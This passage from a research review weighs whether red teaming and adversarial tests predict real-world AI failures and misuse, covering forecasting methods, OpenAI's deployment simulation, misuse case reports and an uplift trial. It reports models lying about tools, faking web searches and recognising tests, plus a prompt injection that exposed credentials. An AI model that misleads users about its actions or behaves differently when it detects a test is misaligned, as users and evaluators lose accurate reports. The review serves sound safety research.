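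The method was less accurate over the full range of test sizes, where 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten and the average error was about fiftyfold. The other 28% must therefore have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size made little practical difference. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

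The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces a harmful answer, if the model answers each one once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They found that this chance could be high even when no single query was likely to work. A developer who fixed only the worst few queries could therefore leave much of the risk. The forecasts of this chance were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

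Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, so the same information in different words didn't count. In a smaller experiment, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word, such as the name of a necessary ingredient. Forecasts of the worst query were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about three for assuming that the worst query in the small set would remain the worst. This experiment is better evidence that the method works on realistic answers, but it covered only 10,000 queries, and an answer can contain the key word without helping an attacker.

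The method can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive model that could write fewer but better attacks. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the difference between the two models was large, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

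The biggest limitation for predicting misuse is that the simulated attackers did not adapt. They wrote each query without seeing the model's earlier answers, whereas a determined person learns from refusals and may send queries that were never in the sample. The method also assumes that queries in the test and after release come from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release to meet this condition, but they acknowledge that users may change what they ask as models improve. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular service can receive in a day. All the models dated from 2024, and the experiments did not include agents or long conversations.

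Later research has made the probabilities easier to measure. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce an answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000. The average of these weights estimates the original model's elicitation probability. With 500 answers, they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, which usually takes 10 to 20 times as many answers.

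They also tested whether such estimates predict the worst case among new queries. They used 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, measured the risk on 30% of them and accurately predicted the chance that the other 70% would include a query above a given level of risk. This supports the general approach, but the test was easier than Jones and colleagues' test. The second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and because the researchers divided the rewordings at random, versions of the same request appeared in both. Their method also requires access to the model's internal workings, and they tried it only on small open-weight models.

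Two other papers from 2026 offer ways to estimate rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes that its estimates of individual probabilities could serve as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* presents a method that doesn't need access to a model's internals, so outsiders could use it on commercial products. The researchers tested it on ten open-weight models and two frontier models, but they looked for prompts that make a model use excessive computing resources, and their reported probabilities apply to a fixed distribution of prompts. Similarly, Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues checked their forecasts against queries that language models had written or reworded, not queries that people sent after a release.

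## Whether adversarial tests predict failures in ordinary use

To check a forecast of how a model will behave after release, researchers need records of what real users asked and how the model replied. Usually only the developer has them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who all worked at OpenAI, used the company's records to test forecasts based on replaying ordinary conversations with the new model and forecasts based on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They mostly studied failures in everyday use, such as lying about a web search or writing hateful text.

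### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls the replay method deployment simulation. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each off just after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. A language model then checks that reply for each kind of failure, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the team compares the actual failure rate with the forecast.

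Suppose a user spent four messages planning a holiday and then asked ChatGPT to check the train times. The new model receives the conversation up to that request. If it claims to have looked up the times when it hasn't, that counts as one failure. The team can find this failure without having thought of train times in advance, whereas a red team can only test what it thinks of.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve content that OpenAI doesn't allow, and most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for instance by inventing a search result.

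One of the nine, "calculator hacking", first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers found that an automated review of simulated conversations would have revealed the habit before release. But they ran that review afterwards, and the habit was fairly common, so this is only limited evidence that the method catches new failures.

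OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes could cancel out. If it missed half the failures in both sets, the forecast would look accurate even though both figures were half their true values. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, but nobody outside the company could check them against the private conversations.

### Adversarial prompts as a forecast

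The rival forecast used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are prompts from real conversations that had previously led models to misbehave. OpenAI reports how often each new model answers them unsafely. If a new model does so more often than the previous one, the forecast is that the failure will become more common in real use. The prompts cover nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content.

Williams and colleagues looked at failures whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the adversarial prompts did so in seven (54%), which is close to chance. Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses were ties, because none of the models gave an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremism. Without those three cases, the adversarial prompts predicted the direction correctly in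 seven of ten cases and simulation in nine.

On the 14 smaller changes, the adversarial prompts did slightly better than simulation, with nine correct compared with eight. Simulation's advantage therefore comes from a small number of large changes, and a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large.

Models with the same perfect score on an adversarial test can still fail at different rates in real use. Every model had a perfect score on extremism, but the failure rate in real use was 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5, 2.0 for GPT-5.1, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also gave no unsafe answers to the adversarial prompts about non-violent crime, but after its release it complied with such requests in about 11 of every 100,000 replies.

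Violent wrongdoing, which means helping with violence or related crimes, is one of the categories closest to deliberate misuse. At all three releases, the adversarial prompts pointed in the wrong direction:

| New model | Rate in real use, per 100,000 replies | Simulated rate, per 100,000 replies | Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | fell from 35.2 to 19.7 | fell from 26.1 to 14.3 | rose from 1.8% to 4.1% |
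| GPT-5.2 | rose from 19.7 to 24.9 | fell from 14.8 to 6.2 | fell from 4.1% to 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | fell from 24.9 to 15.9 | fell from 26.2 to 15.9 | rose from 2.1% to 2.9% |

Three wrong answers in a row could easily be bad luck. But there is also reason to expect adversarial prompts to mislead, because they test a model on requests that few people send. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages are as difficult as the adversarial prompts. The old model fails on 10% of those and 0.01% of the rest, which gives about ten failures from each group, or 20 in total. The new model fails on 5% of the difficult messages but 0.02% of the others. It looks twice as safe on the adversarial test, yet users see about 25 failures instead of 20.

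The study used a fixed set of prompts without adapting them to the new model, so it provides little evidence of how well a live team of experts would have predicted the same changes. Such a team might have found the new weaknesses that the old prompts missed. To forecast failures in ordinary use, it would still have needed to know how often users send the kinds of messages that trigger those weaknesses.

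### Forecasting the rate

Predicting how often a failure will happen is harder than predicting whether it will become more common. An unsafe answer to 3% of the adversarial prompts doesn't mean that 3% of users' messages will get one, so the researchers had to convert one figure into the other. For each kind of failure they fitted a line to the results for three earlier models:

log q = α log x + β

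Here x is the share of adversarial prompts that the model answered unsafely, q is the failure rate in real use, and α and β set the slope and height of the line. The fitted line then gives the forecast for GPT-5.4. Because the line is fitted to only three points, the test may understate how well adversarial prompts can predict failures in real use.

Simulation gave the better forecast for six of the nine kinds of failure. To compare the methods overall, the researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the number of failures they later counted. For a forecast p and K failures in N replies, the score is:

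−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Simulation had the lower (better) average score. If neither method were better, an advantage this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.047).

This result comes from forecasts that OpenAI registered on April 20, 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out and the day before anyone on the team looked at the real figures. The team had publicly registered earlier forecasts before the release, but it then improved its simulation and made new ones. After looking at the real figures, the team found and corrected an error that had made the adversarial forecasts seem worse than they were. Williams and colleagues say the result should therefore not count as confirmation. With the forecasts registered before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

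A much simpler forecast, that each kind of failure would stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2, did about as well as simulation. Simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. Many of the rates barely changed, and a forecast of no change is hard to improve on in those cases. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds of failure, and simulation came closer on eight of those.

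Some forecasts were very accurate. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and the actual figure was 207. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. Simulation predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast implied that the behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

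To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated setting. The setting accounted for most of the largest errors, and the researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how the software generated replies, which they have since fixed.

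Tools are a more lasting problem. A realistic replay of an agent that can edit files and send network requests needs those files and a network, but giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex, the company's coding agent. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original records, a copy of the code and other aids. The replays therefore looked realistic to a model, but this does not show that forecasts for agents are accurate.

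### Tests that look like tests

Adversarial tests may also predict ordinary behaviour badly because models recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

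A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning for mentions of being tested. In tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In simulated conversations, rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations on every measure.

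These figures are a strong reason to distrust the tests the researchers examined, which covered scheming, cheating, programming, mathematics and other question-answering, but none of them was a red-teaming exercise for misuse. A test in which someone writes like a criminal from an ordinary account may be much harder for a model to recognise than an exam question. The study also doesn't show how many failures a test misses because the model recognises it as a test.

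Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and considers its ways of measuring this imperfect. One of Anthropic's own tests is Petri, an automated tool that puts models through long invented scenarios to see whether they misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes to make it more realistic.

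### Old public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free use of older ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

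The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to help tell common failures from rare ones, even though the conversations were two or three years old, but it is less useful for comparing releases. In Williams and colleagues' version of the experiment, forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Their average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations.

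WildChat contains little work by agents, and forecasts based on it were much worse for the six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll link most closely to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or lying about tools. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they report across eight kinds of misleading behaviour, which include all six, so the two figures probably measure error differently. A separate statistical comparison also found significantly worse forecasts for the six, so the evidence that these forecasts were worse is stronger than the evidence for how much worse they were. Outsiders would need newer public records of agents at work to learn how agents fail.

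WildChat also provides some evidence in favour of adversarial tests. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to look for any misbehaviour in replies by 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, a test designed to provoke serious misconduct such as deception or helping with misuse. The two sets of scores ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

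Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. Models that do well in ordinary conversation may also resist serious misconduct, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday faults such as making things up. The models also came out at different times, and if newer ones are generally better at everything, almost any two tests would rank them similarly. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models, though the Petri scores came from a different source. The result still suggests that an adversarial test can distinguish models that differ greatly, even if OpenAI's fixed prompts couldn't reliably predict the smaller changes between one GPT-5 model and the next.

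### Single prompts and refusal rates

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. By that standard, two common kinds of test, those that send the model a single prompt and those that count how often it refuses, are poor guides to ordinary use.

A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score for refusals, but it would leave a person in distress without support or a referral to someone who could help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's view that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends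 counting needless refusals as well as harmful answers, as Scale and Artificial Analysis do.

A model may handle the first message in a conversation well but give a bad answer by the fifth, so single-prompt tests can miss failures. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's example is a user planning a romance scam who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but together they suggest a plan to exploit vulnerable people. Anthropic has a second model play the user and react to each reply. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

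Anthropic bases these recommendations on its own experience, but its earlier results on suicide and self-harm show why it makes them. Tests with single requests missed most of the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Opus 4.1. When those requests involved clear risk, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and Opus 4.1 97.2%. In longer test conversations, the figures were 86% and 56%. When the models had to take over older real conversations partway through, they were 91% and 36%.

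Tests for misuse have the same problem. Cisco's rankings of models differed between single requests and conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that more than half of the models had attack success rates at least 15 percentage points apart in the two formats, so the two formats can't both predict the same real-world failures well.

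Deployment simulation avoids part of this problem because the new model is given everything the user has said so far. But it writes only one reply, and the earlier replies came from the old model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. That finding may hold for ordinary users but not for someone who changes tactics after each refusal.

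### Rare misuse in ordinary traffic

A sample of ordinary conversations includes some with people who mean harm, so OpenAI was able to use one to measure how often its models helped with crime. But such a sample will miss the rarest cases. A simulation of one million conversations, for example, probably won't include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance, much as other researchers have done to estimate rare failures.

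After GPT-5.4's release, researchers checked about 700,000 conversations and found no new kinds of failure, but they could rule out only those that happen more than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the check would notice every new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times.

A larger sample wouldn't help predict misuse that the old conversations don't contain. People may not ask for help with a difficult attack until they hear of a model that can provide it, so replaying their earlier requests wouldn't show how the new model would respond to that one. OpenAI's sample also left out Temporary Chats, which someone planning a crime might well prefer, as well as conversations with attached files, requests sent by other companies' software, and conversations from users who hadn't agreed to let the company use them. Williams and colleagues still recommend adversarial tests for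 failures like these, because a red team can create situations that almost never come up in ordinary use.

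## Whether red teaming predicts deliberate misuse

Samples of ordinary conversations reveal little about whether red teaming predicts deliberate misuse, because few people in them are determined to do harm. Red teams look for weaknesses that criminals could exploit, but a weakness leads to harm only if someone wants to do harm, chooses that model, gets past its safeguards, receives help that makes a real difference, and is able to act on it. Red teaming mainly measures whether someone can get past the safeguards. The testers try to break the model because that is their job, they attack whichever model the developer gives them, and they usually stop once a judge counts the output as harmful.

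A hypothetical example shows how much the other links matter. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a certain crime and 200 of them turn to this model. Half of those 200 get past its safeguards, ten of those 100 receive help they couldn't have found elsewhere, and one of those ten can act on it, so the model contributes to one crime. If the developer overestimates any link tenfold, the forecast will be ten times too high. A precise attack success rate is therefore of little use when the other figures are guesses.

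Before chatbots were common, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed as an open question what skills people need to undermine AI systems and how those skills are distributed. In Gray Swan's contest, about one entrant in four broke a model, which partly answers the question for volunteers but not for criminals. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that automated tests, expert red teaming and uplift trials each assume a different attacker, and asks evaluators to specify which attacker they are assuming.

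Attackers' choices also depend on things no test of the model measures. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025) argues that how often attackers use a model depends both on its technical ability and on outside factors, such as how much money it saves them and how easy it is to use. When the paper appeared, few attackers seemed to have adopted the technology. That has since changed, but the delay shows that a capability can exist for some time before many criminals use it.

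*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate real-world harm from red-teaming results. Specialists write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need, and red teamers record how many they can get the model to answer per hour. The developer adds the time attackers would lose to account bans, which a second team estimates by trying to get round the identity checks. Experts then estimate how long inexperienced attackers would be willing to spend and how likely they would be to succeed. The developer uses these results to calculate how much harm to expect with the model on the market and without it.

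This method usefully accounts for attackers' effort, which a simple success rate leaves out. Most attackers would have no reason to spend 40 hours on jailbreaks to save 20 hours of research. But the developer in the paper is hypothetical, and the estimates of attackers' patience come from surveys of experts, so the method still needs checking against what attackers do.

### When blocked attackers switch models

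An attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards may use another model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 capable attackers try a model whose safeguards fail against half of them. Of the 50 it blocks, 90% switch to an equally useful open-weight model, so 95 attackers get help. The developer then improves the safeguards until only five attackers get through. Of the 95 now blocked, about 86 switch, so roughly 90 attackers still get help. The better safeguards have cut the break rate by nine-tenths but the number of attackers who get help by only about a twentieth.

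If b is the break rate and s is the share of blocked attackers who switch, the share who get help is:

b + (1 − b) × s

Better safeguards therefore reduce the total by the fall in b multiplied by (1 − s). If only 20% of blocked attackers switched, the same improvement would reduce the number who get help from 60 to 24. The red-team result is the same in both cases. The developer's own records would also be the same, because they would show only misuse of its own model, which would fall from 50 cases to five either way.

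Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes a clear example of switching to another model. In May, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and later modified the service to send biology requests to more permissive models.

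Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant harm, so this may not have been misuse, but someone who did mean harm could use the same fallback. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

Attackers who switch models can still end up with less useful help. In another case in Anthropic's report, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, but the company's filters confined the work to two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had given mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning. If the open model in the invented example were only half as useful, counting each attacker who switched as half would lower the total from 72.5 to about 48. Safeguards would then prevent a good deal of harm, even though most attackers would still get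 some help.

### What developers have recorded

No published study appears to have measured how well red-team findings predicted later misuse. The nearest substitute is to compare the kinds of harm found in tests with the cases in developers' threat reports. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) made a related comparison using 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Unreliable answers and bias were the most common problems in those cases, while academic papers often concentrate on adversarial attacks. But the database would not include crimes that nobody traced to a model, so it may undercount misuse in particular.

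Threat reports have a different bias. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. It says the cases it published in September 2026 were the most notable and novel it had found. Such reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is.

The warnings about cyberattacks were right about the kind of harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to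 classify.

Some of these attackers had little skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding ability who sold AI-written ransomware. Google has reported similar growth in cyber misuse. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware in active use that used AI to change its behaviour while running. Google has since reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet) that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this.

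Fraud is harder to compare with red-team results because much of it needs no jailbreak. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps, and they chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. A red team that judged each reply separately would probably have recorded no failure.

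A weapons procurement case raises the same difficulty. Someone buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers asked Claude for price comparisons, supplier searches and help with tender documents. Anthropic says each request seemed mundane by itself. To find this kind of misuse, testers would have to carry out a whole scheme with the model and then judge the result.

Red teamers also warned that models could produce propaganda, and influence operations have used them to do so. But most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people. One French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages, with little sign that anyone read them. A red team could have counted every article as a success. The operations that reached the most real people could broadcast through state media, an advantage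 that didn't come from the model.

Refusals didn't necessarily end an operation. Claude refused to help a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, so he attributed the claims to anonymous sources. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. In a red-team report, refusals like these would count only as successful defences.

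The gap between warnings and recorded misuse is widest in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report all involve working scientists, and none describes a novice trying to make a weapon. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices from recreating known weapons, but the cases that worried its investigators mostly involved experts studying or modifying viruses and toxins. There may be no novices attempting this, the safeguards may have deterred them, or nobody may have noticed them.

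### How attackers got access

Most red teamers use an account the developer knows about, but many of the attackers in Anthropic's report used someone else's. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill the key's owner. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

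When an attacker uses a stolen key, the requests look like the key owner's, and the owner is billed for them. Stolen keys also weaken the assumption that a developer can soon ban anyone who keeps trying jailbreaks. A ban only briefly interrupts an attacker who has more stolen keys, and it risks cutting off a legitimate customer.

Resellers provide another route by offering access to people in countries the developer doesn't serve, often through networks of fake accounts. One reseller in the report sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly used a different model, and its software stole customers' real Anthropic credentials for sale to other resellers. Testing the model's answers would reveal none of this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticizes AI red teams for concentrating on how a model behaves and neglecting the applications and social settings around it.

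Prompt injection, which red teams have tested extensively, has worked in a real attack much as the tests suggested it would. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system read, and the system disclosed its credentials. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but never got it.

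Some attackers want to copy a model's abilities. In February 2026, Google (2026) said it hadn't seen advanced state-linked hacking groups attack frontier models directly, but it had stopped frequent attempts by private companies to copy a model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges aimed at such copying between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, a complaint in which Anthropic has a commercial interest. Copying also affects forecasts of misuse because, according to Anthropic, its safeguards don't transfer to the copies, which gives blocked attackers more capable models to switch to.

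### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. According to Guru and colleagues, the attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to freely available penetration-testing tools. Claude then ran commands itself, interpreted the results and chose the next step, from scouting a network to taking its data. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

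The case received Anthropic's maximum risk score of 100, although the group had used only 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. The difference was the software around the model, which let the model carry out many stages of an attack without waiting for a person. A red team that tests each technique with a separate prompt could correctly report that the model assists with all of them and still greatly underestimate what a well-organised attacker would do.

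AI CERTs, a certification vendor, repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but also reports that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. It doesn't name the researchers or explain their concerns further. Their doubt is still reasonable, since only Anthropic has the conversations, and a company that sells both AI and AI security benefits from a story about how powerful its model is. But telling that story also meant admitting that attackers used its product to break into governments.

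Anthropic's September 2026 report gave outsiders more to check by listing internet addresses and domains that attackers used in several later operations. Microsoft had described one of the methods, an attack on hotel guests through their WiFi, two months earlier. This makes it more credible that attackers now use AI agents in real intrusions, but it doesn't confirm the 90% figure for the 2025 campaign. The campaign also isn't evidence that red teaming predicted anything, unless someone can produce a forecast made beforehand.

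### Practice networks and real intrusions

Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to measure how much of an attack a model can complete. A range tests an agent better than a list of prompts does, because the agent has to work out how to get from one machine to the next. But the testers have the model attempt the whole attack, while real attackers often use a model for only part of one.

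In Guru and colleagues' data, only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Most used it for preparation, such as writing or disguising malware. The 54 had higher average risk scores than the others, so a range tests something that higher-risk attackers want to do, but it doesn't resemble what most of the recorded attackers were doing.

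Tests on practice networks can also miss what makes AI valuable to a criminal. Anthropic says none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. Attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and software that nobody had updated, but they worked faster and attacked more victims with fewer people. In one breach of a software company, they went from first access to mass theft of data within hours. A model that can't finish the hardest practice network may still let one person do the routine work of a team.

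*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to connect test results to real-world risk. The researchers first model the risk from several kinds of attack without AI, then estimate how AI would change it at each stage and combine the estimates in a network of probabilities. This lets them use a cyber range result or benchmark score as one input to a larger risk calculation. But the estimates come from human experts and language models, so researchers would still need records of real attacks to check the calculated risk.

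### Harmful answers and real uplift

A model's detailed answer to a dangerous biology question may not help someone do harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices with related laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

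The researchers used models without safety classifiers, so participants had no filters to get past and the trial in effect began at the fourth link of the chain. Its main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with the models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

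Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with the models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than people without them, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%). Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that the models would multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

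The participants' records help explain why the models' strong answers on tests didn't lead to more success in the lab. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and chemicals wrong, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

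Before the trial's results were known, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Both estimates were too high, and the large benefit they expected from the model didn't appear. A red team that treats every accurate-looking answer as uplift will probably overestimate the benefit too.

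Developers still can't ignore dangerous answers, because newer models may make fewer mistakes and people are becoming more skilled at using them. The participants were novices, so the result is weak evidence of how much a trained virologist would gain. It also doesn't show that the successful participants could have made a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each skill separately. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial and advised on its design, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over it.

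### Why correct and mistaken warnings look alike

In principle, researchers could judge a red team by sorting weaknesses into four groups, based on whether the team found them and whether attackers later used them. The table gives likely examples, but some groups are much harder to fill than others.

| | Attackers used it | No recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| Red team found it | A correct warning, such as planted instructions that make an AI system reveal its credentials | A false alarm, a successful repair or misuse that nobody detected, such as novices seeking help with biological weapons |
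| Red team missed it | A missed danger, such as a dating scam in which each message looks harmless | Weaknesses that nobody knows about and nobody can count |

Failures that a red team finds but nobody later exploits are the hardest to interpret. If a developer fixes a reported jailbreak and nobody ever uses it, the report may have prevented a crime, but the record looks the same as if no criminal had wanted to use the jailbreak. A red team whose findings always led to effective fixes would therefore appear to have no predictive validity.

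Open-weight models avoid this problem because a developer can't repair downloaded copies, so a weakness would remain in them after researchers published a forecast about its misuse. But no company can watch what people do with a private copy, so researchers would rarely learn whether the forecast came true.

When misuse goes undetected, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. The platform that served virologists used a service with zero data retention, so the content of its requests wasn't kept for investigators to read. Anthropic learned about the network only after one request reached its filter. Another operator may never send a request that reaches the filter, and its misuse could go undetected.

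Detection also depends on what red teams have already found. After a team reports a weakness, the developer may build a filter to catch people who try to exploit it. More such attempts will then be recorded, and the team's warning will seem to have come true even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. Misuse that no one thought to look for will stay rare in the record because no filter was built to catch it.

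Catastrophes are too rare to test whether red teaming predicts them. If developers released 20 similar models and none contributed to a catastrophe, we could be 95% confident only that the chance per release was below 14%. Few people would accept a risk close to that, so years without a disaster can't confirm that a red team's reassuring findings were correct.

### A test developers could run

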